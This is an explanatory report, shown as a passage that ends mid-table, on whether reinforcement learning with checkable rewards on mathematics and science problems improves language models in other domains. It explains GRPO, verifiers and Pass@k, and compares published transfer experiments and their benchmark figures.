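# Does reinforcement learning on science problems make language models better at other things?

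## How models are trained on science problems, and what counts as transfer

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces all its output this way, from small talk to organic chemistry, and training adjusts the probabilities.

Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on a training stage in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check, and other fields have followed. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra et al., 2026), a survey of 28 disciplines, describes a trend towards specialised reasoning models in chemistry, healthcare, astronomy and agriculture. Developers train a model this way on chemistry to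 make it better at chemistry. Whether it also gets better at law, planning or software depends on how the training works and on what counts as improvement.

### From raw text to rewarded answers

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, most of it from the web. They adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on what happens after pretraining, uses Llama 3.1 405B Base as an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then moves on to governors, a plant-breeding treaty and a note on the calendar.

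Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses, token by token. People wrote most of the early examples, but stronger models now write many of the new ones. The open model Tülu 3 was trained on about a million examples. Many developers then tune the model to human preferences about tone and helpfulness, a stage that matters less here.

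In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples several answers to each problem, an automatic checker grades them, and an update makes the correct answers more likely. SFT usually goes through its data once or twice, but according to Lambert, RLVR may go through the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Tülu 3, whose developers coined the name RLVR, used only about 10,000 problems. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 demonstrated the method at scale.

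RLVR trains a model on text it has just produced itself, which researchers call on-policy training, while SFT usually uses text from another source. This difference affects how much of its earlier ability the model loses.

Studies compare the trained model with a "base model", meaning the model before the training under study. A base model in this sense may already have had some training beyond pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which could already follow instructions.

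### One step of the training

Most of the studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). An older method needed a second model, about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO drops the second model and compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same problem.

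Suppose the model writes eight answers to one physics problem and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage":

- each correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
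- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The update applies that number to every token of the answer. It raises the probability of each token in the two correct answers, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers it for each token in the six wrong ones, with a weight of 0.58, so the weights sum to zero across the eight answers. The update doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer. It makes a sound line of algebra less likely if the final result is wrong, and a lucky guess more likely if the result is right. Steps that tend to lead to correct results are reinforced overall only across many answers, which is one reason real runs are large. Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems per step, for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million answers. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and, in its original form, penalises drift from a reference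 copy.

The same sum for other results shows where the learning happens:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When few of the answers to a problem are correct, training strongly reinforces each correct one. The last column matters because Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that, for rewards of 1 and 0, the update on a problem equals the standard deviation of its rewards times a contrast between its correct and incorrect answers. This multiplier is largest when half the answers are correct. When all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so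 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Groups of attempts often give no training signal. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group about two times in three. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with no signal at 44% for groups of eight. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), Narayanan, Bou and colleagues saw it reach 90% of a batch. *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. Lambert reports that many developers also test the problems beforehand and keep those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. So RLVR mostly trains models on problems they can already solve sometimes, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether it adds anything new.

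### Checking the answers

The program or model that decides whether an answer earns a reward is the verifier, and it differs a good deal between fields.

Mathematics problems have the simplest automatic check. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that a short script can find. In Lambert's example, the problem is to add up the primes below 20. The script extracts the model's answer, 77, compares it with the stored answer and returns 1, without checking the working. A simple text comparison would mark 1/2 wrong if the stored answer were 0.5, so Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, added a program that handles differences in notation and algebraic form. Their training set, GURU, has 92,000 problems from six domains.

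For code, the verifier runs the model's program on a list of tests. One test might check that a function for Fibonacci numbers returns 55 for the tenth. In GURU, a program earns the reward only if it passes every test; other set-ups give partial credit.

Chemistry is harder because a question can have many right answers. For example, many molecules can share one formula. The model writes its proposed molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecular structure as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO), and a software package called RDKit parses the line and checks it against the request. Narayanan and colleagues used this method for much of the training of their chemistry model, ether0. For tasks it could not check, they used one predictive model to estimate whether an edited molecule would dissolve better and another to predict what a proposed reaction would produce, so any errors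 in those predictions carried over into the reward.

Answers to open-ended science questions can't be checked by matching a single string or running a test. GURU instead uses a small grading model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to compare the trained model's answer with a reference answer and judge whether one implies the other. Cheng and colleagues considered both the science questions and this grader noisier than those in other domains, so they filtered the science questions more strictly. They kept 3,600 of 232,000 science problems, compared with about a third of the mathematics problems.

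### What counts as transfer

A test is in-domain if it comes from the same field as the training problems, and out-of-domain otherwise. Transfer is a gain on out-of-domain tests.

Near transfer is a gain on tasks that resemble the training problems. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training on graph problems improved the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on a competition mathematics test by 21.0%. Llama models, from a different developer, gained little outside the problems they trained on.

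Far transfer is a gain on tasks that don't resemble the training problems, such as when training on chemistry improves answers to legal questions. Transfer from mathematics to planning is a less extreme example. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, its accuracy on the planning task BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9%.

There is no standard measure of the distance between two fields, but in *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured transfer at different distances within one field. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 64 programming-contest problems, then tested it at four increasing distances: the same problem in another programming language, the same problem with a new story, a different problem of the same algorithmic type, and a problem chosen without regard to the original. They compared reinforcement learning with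 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at the point where each model solved about 70% of its training problems. Reinforcement learning raised success by 38, 14, 8 and 12 percentage points at the four distances. SFT raised it by 20 points at the first distance, left it unchanged at the second, and lowered it by 6 and 2 points at the third and fourth. Reinforcement learning transferred better, but its gain was still much larger at the first distance than at the others. Even the most distant test problems were programming problems, so they were much closer to the training problems than chemistry is to law.

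Forgetting is a fall in performance outside the training domain. Shao and colleagues saw it during continued pretraining, before any reinforcement learning, when they trained a small model on code and then on mathematical text. During the mathematical training, its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 25.0% to 12.2%. But its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, rose from 25.0%, the score expected from guessing, to 36.2%. One round of training can therefore cause both transfer and forgetting, and an average over many tests can hide both.

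Suppose a score does go up. The model may have acquired an ability, or it may now use reliably an ability it already had. Researchers call the latter elicitation, and the usual instrument for telling the two apart is Pass@k: the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a given problem with probability r on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

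1 − (1 − r)^k

and Pass@k is the average of this over the test. Programming researchers used the measure first. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) extended it to every task with a verifiable reward, as a gauge of what a model can solve at all.

Pass@1 and Pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model is tested on two problems and, before training, solves one 40% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 21% and its Pass@100 is about 93%. After training, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Pass@1 has more than doubled, to 45%, but Pass@100 has dropped to 50%.

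In 2024, Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise their model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The model's most common answer over many attempts was also correct more often. But Pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts, did not improve. They concluded that the training had made correct answers more likely without adding to the model's fundamental capabilities, which makes this a case of elicitation. Pass@k can be misleading on multiple-choice questions, because sixteen random guesses among four options will include the right one 99% of the time.

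Learning the answer format is a cruder form of elicitation. A model fresh from pretraining may reach the right answer but fail to present it in the required format. RLVR on almost any subject can fix this, which raises scores across subjects. To guard against this effect in the GURU experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained until scores levelled off and repeated the work on a larger model that follows instructions better. These steps make their training domains comparable with one another, but comparisons with the base model still include the gain from formatting.

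### The tests that recur

The same few tests appear in study after study.

| Test | What it contains |
|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 competition problems taken from MATH, each with a short final answer |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
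| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, collected by date so that testers can pick ones newer than a model's training data |
| IFEval | About 500 prompts with instructions a program can check, such as a minimum number of words |
| Logic-grid ("zebra") puzzles | Clues about position and identity from which the solver works out who lives in which house and owns what |

Whether a score on one of these benchmarks counts as transfer depends on what the model trained on. GPQA Diamond is at least partly in-domain for a model trained on chemistry, but out-of-domain for one trained only on mathematics. The benchmark's size also affects how to interpret a change in score. A year's AIME has 30 problems across two papers, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

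### Two questions to keep apart

To measure whether training on science problems improves other abilities, one must compare the same model before and after that training, on the same out-of-domain tests, with nothing else changed. Released models seldom allow this comparison. DeepSeek R1, for instance, went through a round of supervised fine-tuning partway through its training, and about a quarter of the examples were general queries, so a gain in its general conversation may not have come from training on reasoning problems.

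A model can have general ability whether or not its science training improved that ability. Measuring it requires testing only the finished model, with no comparison to the model before training. ether0 started from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, a general-purpose assistant, and could have kept much of that model's competence even if the chemistry training added nothing to it. A weak model might gain ten points on legal questions from physics training and still be of no use to a lawyer. The finished model's ability is what matters for a rule that exempts scientific AI because it is supposedly narrow.

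## Experiments that train on mathematics alone and test elsewhere

Many experiments on transfer train models only on mathematics. If such a model gets better at programming or medical questions, the improvement can't come from practice in those subjects. Mathematics is not an experimental science, so the results apply to chemistry or biology only by analogy. Two research groups have trained the same model on nearly the same problems, so readers can check one group's scores against the other's.

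### An audit of released models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began by testing more than 20 openly available models that had already gone through reasoning training. They used twelve tests in three groups:

- **Mathematics:** MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems
- **Other reasoning:** GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench (multiple-choice questions about planning) and HEAD-QA (exam questions for healthcare specialists)
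- **Non-reasoning:** IFEval, CoQA (a conversation of questions about a passage), HaluEval (telling facts from fabrications) and MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event lasts)

To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the gain on each test as a fraction of the base model's score, so a rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 0.25. The next step is to average these gains within each group. The index for a group is then

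index = (average relative gain in the group ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100%

A value of 100% means that scores on the outside tests rose by the same proportion as scores on the mathematics tests. Huan and colleagues count any value above zero as positive transfer.

Huan and colleagues listed indices for 15 models, nine trained by SFT and six by reinforcement learning. On the non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models had a negative index, from −3.1% to −166.3%, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models had a positive one. On the other reasoning tests, the two methods differed much less, and 14 of the 15 models had a positive index. They concluded that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains. Their figures support this for conversation and instruction-following, but not for science, code and planning.

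The audit can't establish that the training method caused the difference, because the two groups of models had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as assistants that could already follow instructions and might lose that ability in training, while all six reinforcement-learning models began as purely pretrained models that could still acquire it. One pair avoids this problem because both models were trained from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same collection of problems. Huan and colleagues compared General-Reasoner, a reinforcement-learning model, with an SFT model that they trained themselves. On the non-reasoning tests, the index was +38.9% for General-Reasoner and −56.6% for the SFT model. However, the collection covers chemistry and business as well as mathematics, so the comparison provides little evidence about transfer from mathematics alone.

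### One set of problems, two training methods

For a cleaner test, Huan and colleagues themselves trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. In the RLVR run, they used GRPO for 140 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each, making about one and a half passes through the dataset.

For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, solve the same problems, kept the solutions with correct answers and trained on them for one and a half passes. They made two versions. One imitates the long solutions that the larger model writes in its "thinking" mode, and the other imitates the shorter solutions it writes with that mode off. The scores, in per cent, were:

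| Test | Base model | RLVR | SFT, long solutions | SFT, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 22.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HEAD-QA | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
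| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

RLVR raised all twelve scores. The gains of 15 points on graduate-level science questions and 11 on programming are the best evidence in the study for transfer from mathematics. SFT on long solutions did almost as well on AIME and GPQA Diamond, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions.

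Some of the SFT losses look like failures to give a usable answer. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a statement is factual or made up, so guessing should score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% is probably answering in a format the scoring program doesn't accept. That would still be a defect for users, but a different one from losing knowledge.

The comparison may also have been unfair to SFT. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was 50 times higher for SFT than for RLVR. The SFT run may have been too short as well. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that during SFT on long solutions, scores outside the training domain first fall, then recover and improve if training continues. After one and a half passes through the training data, when the model was tested, those scores could have been near their lowest.

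In the 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues report further experiments and narrow their explanation. They now identify on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning. On this account, SFT does harm when the model imitates text from another source, which moves it further from its original behaviour.

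### Recalculating the index

Huan and colleagues (2025) report an index of 79.6% for the RLVR model on the other reasoning tests. The scores in their table don't support the index's apparent meaning, that most of the improvement in mathematics carried over.

The relative gains in mathematics were 3.28 and 3.09 on the two AIME papers, 0.45 on MATH500 and 0.21 on OlympiadBench, an average of 1.76. On the other reasoning tests they were:

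- GPQA Diamond: (57.7 − 42.6) / 42.6 = 0.35
- LiveCodeBench: (40.6 − 29.7) / 29.7 = 0.37
- ACPBench: (65.4 − 10.7) / 10.7 = 5.11
- HEAD-QA: (40.2 − 37.6) / 37.6 = 0.07

Their average is 1.48, so the index is 1.48 / 1.76, or 83.9% when calculated from unrounded values, not 79.6%. ACPBench accounts for 87% of the total. Without it, the average falls to 0.26 and the index to 15.0%.

| Training | Printed index, other reasoning | Recalculated | Recalculated without ACPBench |
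|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 79.6% | 83.9% | 15.0% |
| SFT, long solutions | 68.6% | 85.7% | −0.5% |
| SFT, short solutions | 741.5% | 741.5% | −24.9% |

The recalculation also reverses the ranking that the printed figures suggest. With ACPBench included, SFT on long solutions scores slightly higher than RLVR. The printed 68.6% is the same number as that model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. Without ACPBench, RLVR is clearly ahead. Another weakness of the index is that it divides by the gain in mathematics. SFT on short solutions improved mathematics least, so its index was the largest, 741.5%.

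The 2025 text also misstates the RLVR model's average on the other reasoning tests as 60.0%, but the four scores average 51.0%. The same table lists the model as 5.1 points ahead of the better SFT model, which averaged 45.3%, and that lead fits an average near 50%.

ACPBench has such a large effect because the base model scored only 10.7% on it, less than guessing would normally give on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form. When another group tested the same base model on ACPBench, it scored 54.3%. With that as the baseline and the same final score, the index would be about 14%.

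The non-reasoning index has a similar problem. The printed value for RLVR, 29.3%, is correct, but CoQA accounts for 88% of the total gain, and without it the index is 4.6%. Unlike the SFT models, the RLVR model kept its ability to follow instructions, but it improved only a little on most of these tests.

### The same problems on another model

The group that measured 54.3% was Cheng and colleagues, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They took 48,000 mathematics problems from the set that Huan and colleagues had assembled and used RLVR to train both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They then ran 18 tests, 14 of them outside mathematics. The scores before and after training, in per cent, were:

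| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 11.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| DELTA (programming) | 11.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
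| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| HEAD-QA | 36.1 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | 42.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
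| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Qwen improved on eight of the outside tests and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. The two models moved in opposite directions on eight tests. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Gemma's drop on GPQA Diamond amounts to about four of 198 questions, and neither model's HEAD-QA score changed by a full point. But on planning, tool use and common sense about time, there were clear gains for one model and losses for the other. The models also moved in opposite directions on the planning task BoxNet, where Qwen improved and Gemma fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

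Both models got worse at following instructions and at refusing harmful requests, though Gemma's losses there were under two points. Qwen lost about eight points on each refusal test. Reasoning benchmarks alone would not have shown that side effect.

The average gains depend heavily on CoQA, one of the 14 outside tests. Across all 14, Qwen gained an average of 3.4 points and Gemma 0.9. Without CoQA, Qwen gained 0.5 and Gemma lost 1.1. Cheng and colleagues scored CoQA by comparing the words of each answer with those of a short reference answer, so a model can score higher by leaving out surplus words. Qwen's rise from 11.8% to 53.6% on CoQA after training on mathematics may therefore reflect the form of its answers more than better reading.

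Gemma's results also need cautious interpretation because the model improved so little at mathematics that it had little to transfer. Its scores on MATH500 and the two AIME exams rose by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 14.0 for Qwen. The experiment does show that the same training can disturb other abilities even when it improves mathematics only slightly.

Cheng and colleagues also trained both models by SFT on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 outside tests. Qwen's fell on ten, but its GPQA Diamond score rose to 56.1%, compared with 47.3% after RLVR. Both SFT models scored zero on the Science test. That test limited responses to 4,096 tokens, and a model that imitates long solutions could easily reach the limit before it answers.

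In another run, Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics set. After the same 200 steps, Qwen scored 30.2% on CodeContests, compared with 23.6% after training on mathematics alone, and 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1%. At least in this run, mathematics alone was not the best training even for a mathematics test. Instruction-following fell a little further, to 56.7%.

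Gains outside mathematics grew with the amount of training. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of the mathematics-only run on Qwen. According to these curves, each doubling of the number of steps added about 5.4 points on AIME 2024 (mathematics), 4.3 on ACPBench (planning) and 1.1 on LiveCodeBench (programming). They then continued the run to step 350, and the curves predicted the later scores well for mathematics but less reliably for programming and planning.

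### Larger and smaller models

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied the effect of model size. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on the mathematics part of GURU, with the easiest problems first. They included pretrained and instruction-tuned versions and ran each configuration three times.

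Tan and colleagues found that their models improved on mathematics tests of every difficulty, from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024. Outside mathematics, they used one test each for programming (HumanEval), science (SuperGPQA) and logic (zebra puzzles). The programming and science scores rose only slightly, and the larger models got worse at the logic puzzles. Tan and colleagues described the transfer to other domains as negligible.

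Unlike Gemma, these models learned a good deal of mathematics, and the larger ones learned more from the same number of problems, so weak training can't explain the weak transfer. The losses on logic puzzles count particularly against the idea that mathematics teaches general deduction, because solving such puzzles consists almost entirely of working through constraints.

### What could reconcile the results

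The researchers disagree partly because they measured gains differently. Huan and colleagues treated any index above zero as positive transfer, while Tan and colleagues judged whether the gains were large. The 2.6-point rise on HEAD-QA counts as transfer by the first standard but could easily be called marginal by the second.

Relative gains also make transfer harder to judge because they give most weight to the tests on which the base model did worst. A gain of five percentage points is a 50% relative gain for a model that starts at 10%, but a 10% relative gain for one that starts at 50%. In percentage points, the RLVR model of Huan and colleagues gained 26.2 on mathematics and, with ACPBench excluded, 9.5 on the three remaining non-mathematical reasoning tests, which is 36% of the mathematics gain. The same experiment thus gives a transfer figure of 84%, 15% or 36%, depending on which tests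 are included and whether gains are relative or in percentage points.

Percentage points also bring the two Qwen3 experiments closer together. Both groups used MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and both used GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and HEAD-QA:

| Experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base | Average gain, three mathematics tests | Average gain, three outside tests | Outside gain per point of mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
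| Huan and colleagues | 32.9 | 9.5 | 0.29 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 14.0 | 3.9 | 0.28 |

In both experiments, scores on the outside tests rose by a little under 0.3 points for each point gained in mathematics. The main difference was that Cheng and colleagues' model improved less than half as much in mathematics, despite being trained with the same algorithm and learning rate for more steps. Two runs are too few to establish a constant rate, and the results didn't agree on every test. HaluEval scores rose by 5.0 points in one experiment and fell by 6.7 in the other.

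The study by Tan and colleagues is harder to compare with the other two because it shares no test outside mathematics with them. Its programming test, HumanEval, leaves less room for improvement than LiveCodeBench because it consists of short exercises, many of which a large model can already solve before further training. Tan and colleagues also wrote a separate prompt for each domain. This may have helped the models answer in the right form before reinforcement learning, removing some of the easy gains that training can otherwise produce.

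The base model matters as well. In the audit by Huan and colleagues, the four reinforcement-learning models built on Qwen2.5 had indices on the other reasoning tests of, from smallest model to largest, 93.7%, 10.0%, 59.9% and 15.8%. Only the low values fit the weak transfer that Tan and colleagues saw in the same family, and size doesn't explain the pattern. Results on the newer Qwen3 models have been more favourable. In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with an extra reward for correct answers whose reasoning resembled an expert's. They report transfer to GPQA Diamond and to MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

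In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen gained and Gemma lost, which also suggests that the base model matters. But the two models come from different developers and were pretrained on different data, and Gemma-3-12B-IT had also been instruction-tuned, while Qwen3-14B-Base had not. Either the model family or the instruction tuning could explain the contrast. Cheng and colleagues favour an explanation based on the solution strategies each model already preferred. Repeating the experiment on the purely pretrained version of Gemma would help separate the effect of model family from that of instruction tuning.

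## Experiments that compare science with other training domains

Experiments that train only on mathematics do not show whether science problems would have the same effect. To find out, researchers train copies of one model on different subjects, including science, and give every copy the same tests. The results form a transfer table, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. Almost any RLVR run raises some scores, so researchers must compare the science row with the others to learn whether the science problems contributed to a gain.

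### The GURU transfer table

Cheng and colleagues made such a table from GURU, their collection of checkable problems. (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the study of Qwen and Gemma, is a separate work whose first author is also named Cheng.) They drew 3,000 problems at random from each of six domains:

- **Mathematics:** competition problems
- **Code:** programming problems
- **Science:** university- and PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from the web
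- **Logic:** zebra puzzles, ordering puzzles, searches through a network of facts, and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI
- **Simulation:** working out a program's output from its input, or the reverse, without running it
- **Tables:** questions about tables of data

They used GRPO to train the purely pretrained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, one copy per domain and one on all 18,000 problems together. The 7-billion-parameter model gained the following, in percentage points:

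| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
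| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

Science training improved mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did. It raised MATH500 from 57.0% to 78.8%, compared with 74.6% after mathematics training, and AIME 2024 from 5.0% to 17.1%. It helped little in other domains, and two-thirds of its total gain outside science came from mathematics. The 2.7-point gain on logic came entirely from a set of 100 ordering puzzles, while scores on zebra puzzles and ARC-AGI didn't change.

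Cheng and colleagues concluded that mathematics, code and science benefit readily from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and tables need their own data. They suggest that the first three are common in pretraining text, so the model already has knowledge that reinforcement learning can draw out. Partly because of Pass@k curves, they think the training may teach new skills in the other three.

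*What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where many of the researchers work, describes mathematics, code and science as skills that reinforce one another. The table only partly supports this. The three did gain from training in other domains, but they were not the best subjects to train on. Simulation training raised code scores by 5.8 points and science scores by 7.7, while science training raised them by 1.3 and 3.7. Logic training also raised code scores more than mathematics or science training did.

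Science training produced the smallest gain of any row on the science test, SuperGPQA. The test's multiple-choice questions cover 285 graduate disciplines, and the training set covered three. Cheng and colleagues used only 200 of the questions. At a score near 28%, that gives a standard error of about three points, so the differences between rows in the science column could be due to chance.

### The larger model

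The results for the 32-billion-parameter model were somewhat different. Science training transferred well to mathematics, but less well than training on other subjects to most other domains. When the individual test scores are averaged within each domain, science training raised mathematics by 24.1 points, code by 9.9, science by 5.9, simulation by 4.6 and tables by 2.8, and lowered logic by 0.4. The gain in code was much larger than at 7 billion parameters, but every other training domain raised code by at least 11.5 points. Science was also the least effective training domain for logic and tables.

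Logic performance also depended less on logic training data in the larger model. Training on mathematics raised its score on ordering puzzles from 39.2% to 54.0% and on zebra puzzles from 0.2% to 9.2%. Zhoujun Cheng told MBZUAI that mathematics training does not improve logic, which matches the smaller model's results better than the larger model's.

The starting scores are a reason for caution about all the gains in mathematics. Before training, the larger model scored 46.9% on MATH500, ten points below the smaller one. The larger model is from the same family and more than four times the size, so its lower score more likely reflects trouble with the answer format than weaker mathematical ability. Training on almost any subject can fix trouble with the format.

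Practice with the required answer format may explain part of the difference in mathematics scores. Cheng and colleagues told the models to put final answers in a box for mathematics, science and tables, as the mathematics tests also require, but used other formats for code, logic and simulation. At 7 billion parameters, the copies that practised boxed answers finished training with MATH500 scores between 72.2% and 78.8%, while the copies trained on code and on logic both finished at 65.0%. But the copy trained on simulation reached 72.6% without practising boxed answers, so the format can't explain all of the difference.

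The way Cheng and colleagues chose checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, also inflates their results. They ran 13 tests every ten steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average, so they used the same tests to select the model and to evaluate it. If a model improved early and later lost ability outside its training domain, the table would show its scores from near its peak. They applied the same rule to every run, so it should distort comparisons between runs less than comparisons with the base model.

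Training on all six domains together matched or beat single-domain training in most columns. But the combined training used six times as many problems, so the result doesn't show that a mixture is better for a given amount of data.

### Harder problems and weaker transfer

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether transfer depends on the difficulty of the training problems. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, either on their full set of mathematics problems or on a filtered set made up mainly of harder ones. The filter removed, among others, problems that a weaker model solved in at least 15 of 16 attempts and problems that a stronger model never solved. The table gives the best scores within the 200 steps, in per cent, with the starting scores from the transfer experiment alongside:

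| Test | Before training | Full set | Harder set | Harder minus full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 57.0 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC (school mathematics contests) | 30.1 | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 72.6 | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.8 | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 49.0 | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 30.5 | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

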